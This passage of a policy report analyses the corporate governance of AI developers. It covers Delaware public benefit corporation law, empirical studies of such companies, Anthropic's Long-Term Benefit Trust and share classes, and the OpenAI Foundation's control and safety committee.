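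Such a plaintiff would still have to overcome section 365(b). According to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, shareholders could allege that directors had stopped pursuing one of the three interests, had pursued it so weakly that they were consciously disregarding it, or had made a trade-off no rational person would make. A developer that employs safety researchers and publishes test results can easily show that it pursues its mission to some degree. A shareholder who wanted the company to be more profitable would face the same obstacle, since the company could just as easily show that it was trying to make money.

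Shareholders may find inspecting a company's documents more useful than suing. Cook criticized the MPower plaintiffs for not using the section of Delaware law that lets them request a company's books and records. Minutes showing that directors had never discussed a known danger would strengthen a lawsuit, and might embarrass a company into acting even without one.

### Becoming a PBC and ceasing to be one

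Delaware originally made it hard to become a PBC. The 2013 law required approval from 90% of the shares in every class, including nonvoting shares. Shareholders who had not agreed to the change could ask a court to determine the fair value of their stock and make the company pay it. A PBC that wanted to give up the status needed approval from two-thirds of the shares in each class.

In 2015 Delaware cut the vote required to become a PBC from 90% to two-thirds. The 2020 amendments removed the special votes for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one, along with the special right to a payout. Either conversion now follows the general rule for charter amendments, which requires a majority of the voting power. In a company with 100 voting shares of a single class, holders of 51 can now turn it into a PBC or turn it back, whereas in 2013 they would have needed 90 to enter and 67 to leave.

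By making PBC status easier to adopt, the 2020 amendments may have encouraged companies to do so. The software company Veeva went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have listed their shares or plan to do so soon. But the amendments also made the form less useful as a commitment, because the statute no longer requires more than a simple majority to abandon it. A founder who wants to restrain future owners would have to write a stricter requirement into the charter.

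Shareholders cannot force unwilling directors to give up public benefit corporation status, because the board has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. The choice of directors therefore matters at least as much as the vote. At Anthropic, the co-founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Unless the charter sets a further requirement, that company could approve or block an exit proposed by the board, whatever the other shareholders wanted.

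### Protection or redundancy?

Supporters of the PBC form argue that it frees directors to sacrifice profit for the public. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo call this "an enormous advantage" for a company that wants to benefit the public and still make money. Under the ordinary rule, directors who turn down a profitable opportunity have to present the decision as good for shareholders in the long run. A PBC's directors can give their real reason, record it in the minutes and defend it in court. On this view, Craigslist's owners chose the wrong legal form for their aims.

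Skeptics reply that directors of an ordinary corporation already have nearly all of this freedom. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports scholars' view that the public benefit corporation form is nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule largely protects an ordinary corporation's directors when they choose to consider other people's interests. Greco and Guarnera describe section 365(b) as, in effect, a statutory business judgment rule.

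Even in a takeover, the difference between PBCs and ordinary corporations may be shrinking. In 2025 Delaware amended section 144, which covers both. According to Greco and Guarnera, the amended section may protect the sale of an ordinary corporation if disinterested directors approved it in good faith and without gross negligence. Cook wrote that he would almost certainly have dismissed the MPower case on this ground even without section 365(b). An ordinary board that accepted a lower bid to benefit the public would still break the rule that price comes first, but shareholders might find it harder to get a remedy.

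PBC status adds more protection when a business reason for the sacrifice is harder to find. An ordinary corporation's directors could easily have justified a two-week pause like the one OpenAI made over Astra, because a model that breaks into other companies' systems invites lawsuits. They would have more trouble justifying an open-ended pause that let rivals take most of the company's customers. If they admitted that they expected shareholders never to recover the loss, they could lose in court, as Henry Ford did. A PBC's directors could admit this and remain within the law. PBC status therefore offers its clearest protection for the most expensive promises, which competition is also most likely to erode.

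Public benefit corporation status may also influence directors even if no one sues. Some directors mistakenly believe that they must maximize the share price, a belief Hart and Zingales blamed for some amoral drift. A charter that explicitly requires directors to consider the public could correct this belief, even if it changed none of their legal options. A director who wants the company to slow down could also use the charter to persuade colleagues who are worried about being sued.

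But the skeptics are right that the law permits directors to put the public benefit ahead of profit without requiring them to. It protected Anthropic's directors when the company dropped its commitment to pause, and would have protected them equally if the company had kept it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" despite their different legal forms. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is a counterexample to that claim, but it is little evidence that the balancing duty makes a difference, since an ordinary board could have defended the same refusal as a way to protect the company's reputation.

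### Laws that can enforce any company's promises

Consumer-protection law can bind a company to its public statements whatever its charter contains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices, such as how it handles their data or tests its products. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed it was investigating possible violations by the two companies. The FTC reportedly requested documents on their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

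According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and require changes to the design of its models. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC can act against a company without owning shares in it or showing that its directors were uninformed or conflicted.

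This kind of law works better for some promises than for others. A company that claims to run a safety test and doesn't has made a false statement. But if a company openly announces that it will no longer pause, it has not deceived customers who sign up afterward. Earlier customers might say the company misled them, but they would have to explain how a promise about dangerous future models affected their decision to buy a chatbot subscription.

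California's SB 53 deals more directly with voluntary commitments than public benefit corporation status does. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which matters because outsiders can seldom see how carefully a company tests its models. New York's RAISE Act also imposes safety duties on large developers regardless of their legal form.

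Under SB 53, the attorney general can enforce a developer's current framework but cannot stop the developer from weakening it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from its compliance document, so the company could also drop the commitment to pause without changing its legal obligations under that document.

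The penalties are small for companies of this size. At the rate of revenue that Mowshowitz reported for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A developer could break its framework many times before the fines alone exceeded the profit from a single early release. The publicity from a successful case might cost it much more, particularly with business customers. Still, unlike the PBC statute, SB 53 gives a public official the power to sue a developer for breaking its own safety rules.

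Four advocacy organizations tried another route on November 12, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent the harm their technology causes. It cites break-ins by AI agents and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, including one in Anthropic's share filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI disaster.

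These are allegations, and the plaintiffs may struggle to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property, as the law generally requires of private parties. Using the warnings as evidence could also discourage developers from being frank about risks. But the plaintiffs can sue without owning $2 million of a company's stock. They are making the same claim against two PBCs, a nonprofit foundation and several ordinary companies, and an order to change dangerous practices could bind all of them.

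## Studies of public benefit corporations outside AI

Delaware law permits a PBC's directors to put the public ahead of profit but seldom requires them to. Studies of companies in other industries could show whether directors use this freedom. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010 and Delaware followed in 2013, so researchers have had more than a decade to study who funds these companies, whether they report on their missions, what their charters contain and how long they last. Researchers have learned much less about whether the legal form changes how a company behaves.

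### How many companies have taken the form

More than 40 states offer some version of the public benefit corporation, but no complete list of these companies exists. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, an annual report from New York University's law school, confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations in the 13 jurisdictions with usable public records. Colorado had 3,057 and New York 2,170, together more than three-quarters of the total. Only about 1,000 of the Colorado companies were in good standing with the state in April 2026, so many of the 7,000 are probably inactive.

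The count omits Delaware, which the researchers expect to be one of the main centers for benefit corporations, because they found no comprehensive public list there. Without a full list, researchers cannot draw a random sample of American benefit corporations, so they study the ones they can find, such as those that raised venture capital or sold shares to the public. These may be unusually successful.

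### Who invests, and how much

Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, obtained a list of PBCs from Delaware's government and searched a commercial database for their funding. They found 295 companies that had together raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 rounds between 2013 and 2019. One of them was MPower, the student lender whose shareholders later lost the first court case on PBC directors' duties.

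Most of the money came from conventional profit-seeking investors. Of the ten investors whose rounds had the largest total value, nine were of this kind, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. The tenth, Omidyar Network, also invests for social impact. PBCs were evidently able to raise money, but they raised less per round than other companies backed by the same investors. The table gives the median round size at each stage.

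| Funding stage | PBCs | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (a training program for start-ups) | $0.085 million | $0.12 million |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early-stage venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later-stage venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

PBCs still raised smaller rounds after Dorff and colleagues accounted for the year and each company's age, funding stage and industry. Investors may have limited their exposure to an unfamiliar legal form, or the PBCs may have needed less money. The comparison covers only investors who had funded at least one PBC, so the disadvantage could be larger if others avoided the form altogether. Round size also does not show whether investors paid less per share or demanded more control.

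The 94 consumer-facing PBCs raised an average of about $13.7 million, compared with $6.6 million for the 191 others. Dorff and colleagues thought the difference could mean that the PBC label attracts customers, or that some companies use it for publicity while pursuing profit as usual. But one company, the insurer Lemonade, raised $480 million. If the study classed it as consumer-facing, leaving it out cuts the consumer-facing average to $8.7 million and removes most of the gap.

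Dorff and colleagues concluded that PBC status was probably a secondary factor in investors' decisions. Investors may tolerate a social purpose when the business is attractive and the purpose costs little. The chief executive of the shoe company Allbirds, another PBC in the study, described the form as a "win-win" for shareholders and the environment. That may be true for a shoe company, but it is not true when a company's mission requires shareholders to give up profit.

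### Lemonade and Veeva on the stock market

Lemonade raised $319 million in its initial public offering in July 2020. In January 2021 the software company Veeva, which was already listed, won more than 99% shareholder support for becoming a PBC, according to the National Law Review's *Public Benefit Corporations are Going Public*. Delaware had required two-thirds support until 2020.

Shareholders might vote this way because they want the company to serve the public, or because they expect to lose nothing from the change. The second reason is plausible because Fisch and Solomon (2021) found, in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, that apart from having to state a social purpose, public benefit corporations do not differ significantly from ordinary corporations in who controls them. Veeva's investors kept their power to elect directors, so they could replace a board that took the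 mission too far.

There is little evidence on how PBC status affects share prices. ImpactAlpha, a publication on social investing, reported early data suggesting that listed PBCs trade at a premium to their peers, whereas Axios thought Anthropic might trade at a discount. The premium could easily come from something else, such as faster growth. A better test would measure how a company's share price moved, relative to those of similar companies, when it announced a conversion to a PBC. Even that would measure how investors expected the change to affect profits, rather than how it affected the public.

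### Missing reports

Most states' laws require a benefit corporation to publish an annual report on its social and environmental performance, one of the few duties that outsiders can check. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) searched in July 2014 for the reports of 123 companies that had become benefit corporations in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia by the end of 2012. Twenty-three were no longer active, and only eight of the other 100 had a report.

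Murray, a law professor, had expected between 30% and 60% to comply. He searched every page of the companies' websites and contacted those without one, all within a week so that companies would not hear about the study and rush to write reports. Twenty-two companies never replied, and some of them may have existed only on paper. Leaving out all 22 raises the rate to only about 10%.

Compliance was still poor several years later. Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, checked the websites of 1,530 companies and found that most had published no report. Many had no website. Some reports were excellent, but these came from companies that had focused on social responsibility or held B Lab's certification before they changed their legal form.

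Weak enforcement is one likely reason. According to Oregon Business' *Benefit Company label marred by confusion and lax reporting practices*, the Oregon agency that registers these companies takes a hands-off approach to their reports. One business owner told the magazine that after certification "you push it aside and get back to your core activity". Minnesota is stricter, since under the *2025 Minnesota Statutes* a company that intentionally fails to file can lose its status, and its shareholders can then demand fair value for their shares. Comparing filing rates in the two states would help show how much penalties matter.

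These results apply only loosely to Anthropic and OpenAI. Delaware requires a statement to shareholders, which a search of websites could miss, and a missing report is more likely to be noticed at a famous company than at a two-person start-up. Still, the studies show that companies can adopt this legal form and then ignore one of its simplest requirements.

### What listed PBCs put in their charters

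A company that wants to protect its mission can write stricter rules into its charter than the law requires. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, examined the charters of all 19 public benefit corporations that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet made an acquisition. He compared 17 of them with 340 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years.

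Only four of the 19 PBCs required more than a simple majority to give up PBC status. Thirteen of the other 15 used supermajority rules to protect other parts of their charters, so inexperience with such rules cannot fully explain the omission. None of the 19 made it easier for shareholders to sue over neglect of the mission. The PBCs shielded directors from shareholder pressure about as much as ordinary companies did, with an average of 5.06 of the six protections that Dammann counted, compared with 5.00 for the ordinary companies.

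Nine of the 19 companies had shares with unequal voting rights, which can keep founders in control but protect a mission only while the founders believe in it. A table in the article gives a far higher proportion for the matched PBCs, so the article's comparison with ordinary companies on this point is unreliable. Twelve of the 19 held B Lab's certification, directly or through a subsidiary, but the certification covers past conduct and does not bind a company in the future.

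Dammann advised lawmakers to wait before tightening the rules, because companies were still experimenting. PBCs whose law firms had more experience with PBC listings were more likely to have protective clauses, which suggests that more PBCs might adopt such clauses as lawyers gain experience. Alternatively, the founders who cared most about the mission may have sought out the most experienced lawyers.

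Dammann's study also comes closest to measuring how listed PBCs behave. Rating agencies gave them environmental, social and governance scores "essentially indistinguishable" from those of ordinary companies. With so few PBCs, a modest difference could go undetected, and such ratings are a poor guide to rare or hidden harms. But the result does not support the claim that PBC status makes companies behave better.

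### Survival and profit

If competition puts responsible companies at a disadvantage, benefit corporations should fail more often than ordinary corporations. *Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) compared 99 benefit corporations that started in California in 2012 and 2013 with a random sample of 138 ordinary corporations from the same years. By 2025, 18 of the benefit corporations (18%) and 34 of the ordinary ones (25%) were still active.

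Staples and Sharma found no statistically significant difference in survival rates and concluded that a social mission does not materially affect survival. Their sample is too small to support such a firm conclusion. By a standard calculation, their data are consistent with a survival rate for benefit corporations anywhere from 17 percentage points lower to 4 points higher. The study also did not measure how the companies behaved. If the benefit corporations acted like their rivals, similar survival rates would not show whether a company can act responsibly and still survive.

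Research on profits mostly concerns B Lab's certification rather than the legal form. In *Benefit corporation certification and financial performance*, Asma-Arikan and Tosun (2024) compared changes in profitability at certified and uncertified British companies. Certified companies that relied heavily on debt became less profitable relative to uncertified ones, while those funded mainly by shareholders did about as well. A company with large interest payments has less money to cover extra costs, which fits Shleifer's view that financially comfortable companies can better afford good conduct. But as Staples and Sharma pointed out, certification costs money and requires outside checks, so it may attract stronger companies than the legal form does.

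### The selection problem

In 2020 the eyewear company Warby Parker gave away a pair of glasses for every pair it sold. Dorff and colleagues noted that it was "not a PBC", but it has since become one. Someone comparing Warby Parker with an ordinary eyewear company today might credit the legal form with a practice that began before the company adopted that form.

The main obstacle to measuring the effect of the public benefit corporation (PBC) form is that cautious founders may be more likely to choose it. Suppose that 100 cautious founders would each keep a costly promise 60% of the time, and 100 other founders only 20% of the time, whatever their charters say. If 40 of the cautious founders and 10 of the others choose the PBC form, PBCs will keep 52% of their promises and ordinary companies 36%, even though the form has no effect.

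Selection can also work in the opposite direction. *Benefit Corporations* (Rocca et al., 2025) surveyed 118 Italian companies that had converted to a similar form and found that their main reason was to strengthen the trust of employees, customers and others they deal with. Companies that seek trust include some that have lost it as well as some that deserve it. The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, for instance, were already dirtier than their competitors.

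If more responsible companies tend to become PBCs, Dammann's result on ratings is more discouraging, because PBCs should then score higher even if the form has no effect. They did not score higher, which suggests either that the ratings are too crude to detect the difference or that listed PBCs were never very different from other companies.

### Designs that come closer

Dammann's matching removes differences in size and age but not in founders' values. Asma-Arikan and Tosun's comparison of changes over time also removes any constant difference between companies, but it would still mislead if a company converted just as its leaders were becoming more responsible for other reasons. A study of Veeva before and after 2021 would have this weakness and would rest on a single company.

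Better evidence would come from companies that became public benefit corporations because of outside pressure. Morrison & Foerster, a law firm, attributes part of the form's growth to B Lab's decision to require it of Delaware corporations that use its certification. Researchers could compare how certified Delaware companies changed after converting with how certified companies changed over the same period in states without the form. Both groups would already have met B Lab's standards. The comparison would be imperfect because a company that disliked the requirement could give up its certification instead.

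Close shareholder votes on becoming a public benefit corporation would offer another test. A company where 51% of the votes favor conversion probably resembles one where 49% do, so later differences between the two would be easier to attribute to the conversion. But such votes can be lopsided, as at Veeva, where more than 99% favored conversion.

Companies that abandon public benefit corporation status could also be informative, particularly if they explained why. Dropping the status shortly before a profitable but harmful decision would suggest that the charter had been a real constraint, while dropping it quietly during a routine reorganization would suggest that it had not. A comparison of charters at one date, like Dammann's, cannot distinguish between these cases.

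The most direct evidence would be a decision in which directors gave up profit because of their charter. Researchers cannot identify such a decision from funding rounds, published reports, ratings or survival rates. They would need minutes or testimony showing that the board expected a lasting loss, could lawfully have avoided it, and gave the public benefit as its reason. They would also need grounds for thinking the board of an ordinary corporation would have chosen differently.

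### Companies the size of AI developers

The largest funding round in Dorff and colleagues' data was $300 million, raised by Lemonade. Anthropic raised about 270 times as much in its share offering. A company's size could strengthen its commitment to its mission, because journalists and regulators watch very large companies closely, or weaken it, because each delay costs investors far more. The existing studies cannot show which effect is larger. Dorff and colleagues excluded Laureate Education, the only listed company that met their criteria, partly because it was much larger than the others.

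The missions also differ. Customers of Allbirds or Warby Parker can see the public benefit and may buy the product because of it, but customers are less likely to choose an AI product because its developer tests for catastrophic risks. Control differs too, because investors do not choose most of the directors at Anthropic or OpenAI. A weak effect at ordinary PBCs therefore does not rule out a stronger one at these two companies, but a stronger effect might come mostly from the trust or foundation rather than from PBC status.

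## The Anthropic trust and the OpenAI foundation: who controls the board

A PBC's charter sets out what directors must weigh, but shareholders choose the directors by default, which gives directors a reason to put the most weight on investors' interests. Anthropic made a similar point when it explained why it had created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It wrote that PBC status allowed directors to balance the public's interests against profit but did not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". By contrast, a nonprofit already controlled OpenAI, and two state attorneys general pressed the company to preserve that control when it became a PBC.

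### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a Delaware trust with five trustee positions. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, so its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. It owns the only share of Anthropic's Class T stock, which earns no dividends and carries no vote on general matters but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors.

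When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who do not specialize in AI would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model was.

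The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that trustees own no stock in the company and do not share in its profits. A trustee therefore loses nothing if a delayed model hurts the share price, but also has little to gain from a fight with management beyond the satisfaction of doing the job well.

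### A majority that lasted a month

Anthropic phased in the trust's power to elect directors. In 2023 the trust could elect one of five, and Anthropic planned to raise this to two and then three as time passed or as it reached fundraising milestones. By 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, the trust's appointees first became a majority on April 14, 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

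Jay Kreps, who held another of the trust's seats, resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors from the trust: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could therefore have settled any vote that split the board this way. The trust could have regained its majority by appointing a fourth director, but the seat was still empty in late October.

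The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to Loops. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a stronger power to block important decisions. Loops read the charter as giving the trustees a warning so that they could try to stop an action through the directors they had elected. On that reading, the trustees have no veto of their own, and their influence depends on directors who may disagree with them.

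### Who holds which shares

Anthropic's charter separates votes from profits by dividing the stock into five classes.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
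| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Election of a majority of directors | No |

Shareholders decide most matters by the general vote, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The co-founders can fill those three seats with the Class F share alone. Anthropic created the share just before the listing, and no later issue of stock can dilute it. According to Lichtenberg, the co-founders would keep this control even if they gave away 98% of their other shares.

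If no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportion as the public's. For example, if the co-founders deadlock over a new director and the Class A votes split 60 to 40, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and outside shareholders decide the election. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

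The co-founders have far more money at stake than the trustees. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost each of them about $1 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would cut the personal loss to about $200 million. The pledge weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it, and someone who plans to fund a charity with the shares may still want the price to rise.

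### What the listing changed

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised nearly $120 billion by Zinner's count, counting extra shares for the banks that ran the sale. About $26 billion of this came from a private sale to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven received Class N shares, so the purchases gave them no say in who sits on the board. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, also without general voting rights.

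These companies could influence Anthropic in other ways. Most of them supply it with chips or computing capacity, and some of their contracts set conditions on when Anthropic can draw further financing. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used those conditions to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic also owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from September 30, whether or not it releases a new model. Directors who want to delay a release have to consider those payments, regardless of who elected them.

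The listing also made such a delay easier to afford, because Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, more than enough to cover that year's commitments. On November 20 the shares closed at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price, even though the buyers knew they could not elect any director against the co-founders' wishes.

### The seventh seat

The trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's board only with the approval of the board's nominating committee. The trust fills three of the seven seats on its own authority, and the general vote fills another three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, known as the "designated" director, but the committee can refuse to approve its choice.

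凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch article, explains that a refusal sends the decision to an employee vote. Employees also vote if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' planned stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

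Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors in that role, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power. The trust's power over the board therefore allowed Amodei, a co-founder, to help vet one of the trust's own choices. The committee's other members could outvote her, so her seat does not give the co-founders control of it.

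Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is true of the designated seat if the committee sides with the founders. They seem to have mainly the power to reject nominees, because the trust still makes the nomination. Founders and employees could protect a sitting director the trust wanted to remove, but they would find it harder to install a candidate the trustees opposed.

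### Counting the votes on a delay

Suppose Anthropic has a profitable new model ready. Its safety researchers want three more months of testing, but the chief executive wants to release the model now. The dispute reaches the board, where the three directors elected in the general vote support the release.

| Directors who want the delay | For delay | For release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four from the trust | 4 | 3 | Delay |
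| The trust's own three, but not the designated director | 3 | 4 | Release |
| The trust's own three, with the designated seat vacant | 3 | 3 | Tie |

If the listed company kept the October rule on ties, the chief executive would settle the third case in favor of the release.

The trustees could respond to a defeat by replacing directors. If one of their own three had voted for the release, they could replace that director themselves. If the designated director had cast the deciding vote, they would need approval from the committee or a majority of the employees to replace that director. Many employees own stock and would lose money from a delay, although they may know more than anyone else about the model's dangers. At OpenAI in 2023, an employee revolt helped return Sam Altman to his job after the board fired him, as Stokel-Walker recalled. Replacing a director also takes time, but a company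 can release a model in a day.

Outside shareholders could do nothing about a 4–3 vote for delay. Together they would have at most 49.9% of the general vote. With the founders' support they could replace the three directors elected by the general vote, but those three already favored the release.

The trust-elected majority could also make the board less cautious. If the Amodeis wanted to delay the model and all four trust-elected directors wanted to release it, the board would vote 4–3 for release. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all held senior positions at very large companies, and being elected by the trust does not guarantee that they are more worried about AI than Anthropic's founders. The structure reduces investors' influence over the decision, but its effect on safety depends on the judgment of the trustees and the directors they choose.

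### Overriding or ending the trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could have terminated the trust, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Loops found no such provision in the company's charter. The charter did allow Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. The investors' power therefore had to come from the trust's own agreement, which was not public in early October. Investors could have had influence without using this power, since trustees might have avoided a confrontation that could end the trust.

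The Class F share changed the balance between founders and investors. If the trust agreement still allows an override, and if that override counts general votes, outside shareholders cannot use it without the co-founders, who would themselves need considerable outside support to reach a supermajority. Amending the charter to abolish the trust's rights would be no easier, because the trust is the only holder of Class T stock, and Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on amendments that harm its special rights.

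Class T stock has no expiry date, but the founders' share will eventually lapse. Ordinary shareholders will then elect three directors without the founders' majority, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point. The board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which matters most if the trust has disappeared too. With seven directors in groups of two, two and three, a buyer with every vote would need two annual elections to replace a majority. This delay would make it harder, but not impossible, for a buyer to impose the dirty option in Hart and Zingales's takeover example.

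Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission obtains the Class T share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This safeguard is limited because those provisions only require directors to balance the mission with other interests, and the new holder would choose most of the directors.

### Who can hold the trustees to their purpose

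A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for neglecting their duties. The trust agreement instead gives the power to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. The company is an awkward enforcer because the trustees are supposed to oversee it. Large stockholders would be more likely to sue trustees who slow the company down than trustees who let it move too fast.

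Anthropic's directors have the same balancing duty as those of any PBC, and only shareholders can enforce it. The people whom a dangerous model would harm have the strongest motive to enforce the mission, but neither the trust nor the charter gives them a way to do so. In practice, Anthropic relies on the trustees' sense of duty, the founders' beliefs and publicity.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the state's account of what followed. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired an investment bank to examine the terms. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". After talks with Jennings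 and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

Jennings announced on October 28, 2025, that she would not object to the revised plan. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose it in court. His conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

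The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Anthropic uses the same name for shares with almost no votes. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the California agreement does not describe that power as "sole", so it does not rule out removal by others. Only the Foundation could choose the replacements. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company, or create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some existing types of stock.

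These powers do not depend on the Foundation's stake of about 26%. If the stake fell to 10%, the Foundation could still appoint every director as long as it kept its Class N stock. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock.

The stake affects the Foundation's incentives. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation planned to spend $25 billion on health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). If a delay reduced OpenAI Group's value by $20 billion, the Foundation's 26% would be worth $5.2 billion less, about a fifth of that pledge. The Foundation's directors therefore have to decide whether a safer model would do more for humanity than the grants they could otherwise make. Anthropic's trustees never face this conflict, because neither they nor the trust has a claim on the company's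 profits.

### Safety decisions at OpenAI

The two attorneys general obtained a rule that goes further than the PBC statute. Under the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They may not consider shareholders' finances, which Anthropic's directors must weigh. For example, if a delay would cost $5 billion, Anthropic's board must weigh that amount against the danger, but OpenAI's board may not count it as a loss to shareholders.

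The rule prevents directors from openly arguing for putting profit first, but they could still reach the same decision by other arguments. Someone must first classify a decision as a safety matter or a commercial one, and a release date is both. A director could also argue that OpenAI needs revenue to stay at the frontier and that staying there serves the mission. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its commitment to pause.

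The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a more concrete power. It can require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives it what the California agreement calls "an effective approval right" over safety and security. Zico Kolter chaired the committee when the restructuring took effect. The chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

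In the dispute over a profitable model, this committee could order three more months of testing without a vote by the company's board. Nobody at Anthropic has an equivalent power under the arrangements in its prospectus and charter, because the trustees can act only by choosing directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, but that committee is part of the board it advises.

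### Two boards with many of the same people

The Safety and Security Committee answers to the Foundation's board, whose members can also sit on the company's board. The agreements required only that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board. They did not bar the committee's other members from serving on both.

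Suppose the Foundation has eight directors, six of whom are also directors of OpenAI Group. The six approve the launch of a model, and the committee blocks it. As the majority of the Foundation's board, they could vote to reduce the committee's powers after notifying California's attorney general. The other two directors could object and alert the state, but they would be outvoted. The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors would be of little use, because the six would have to vote to remove themselves.

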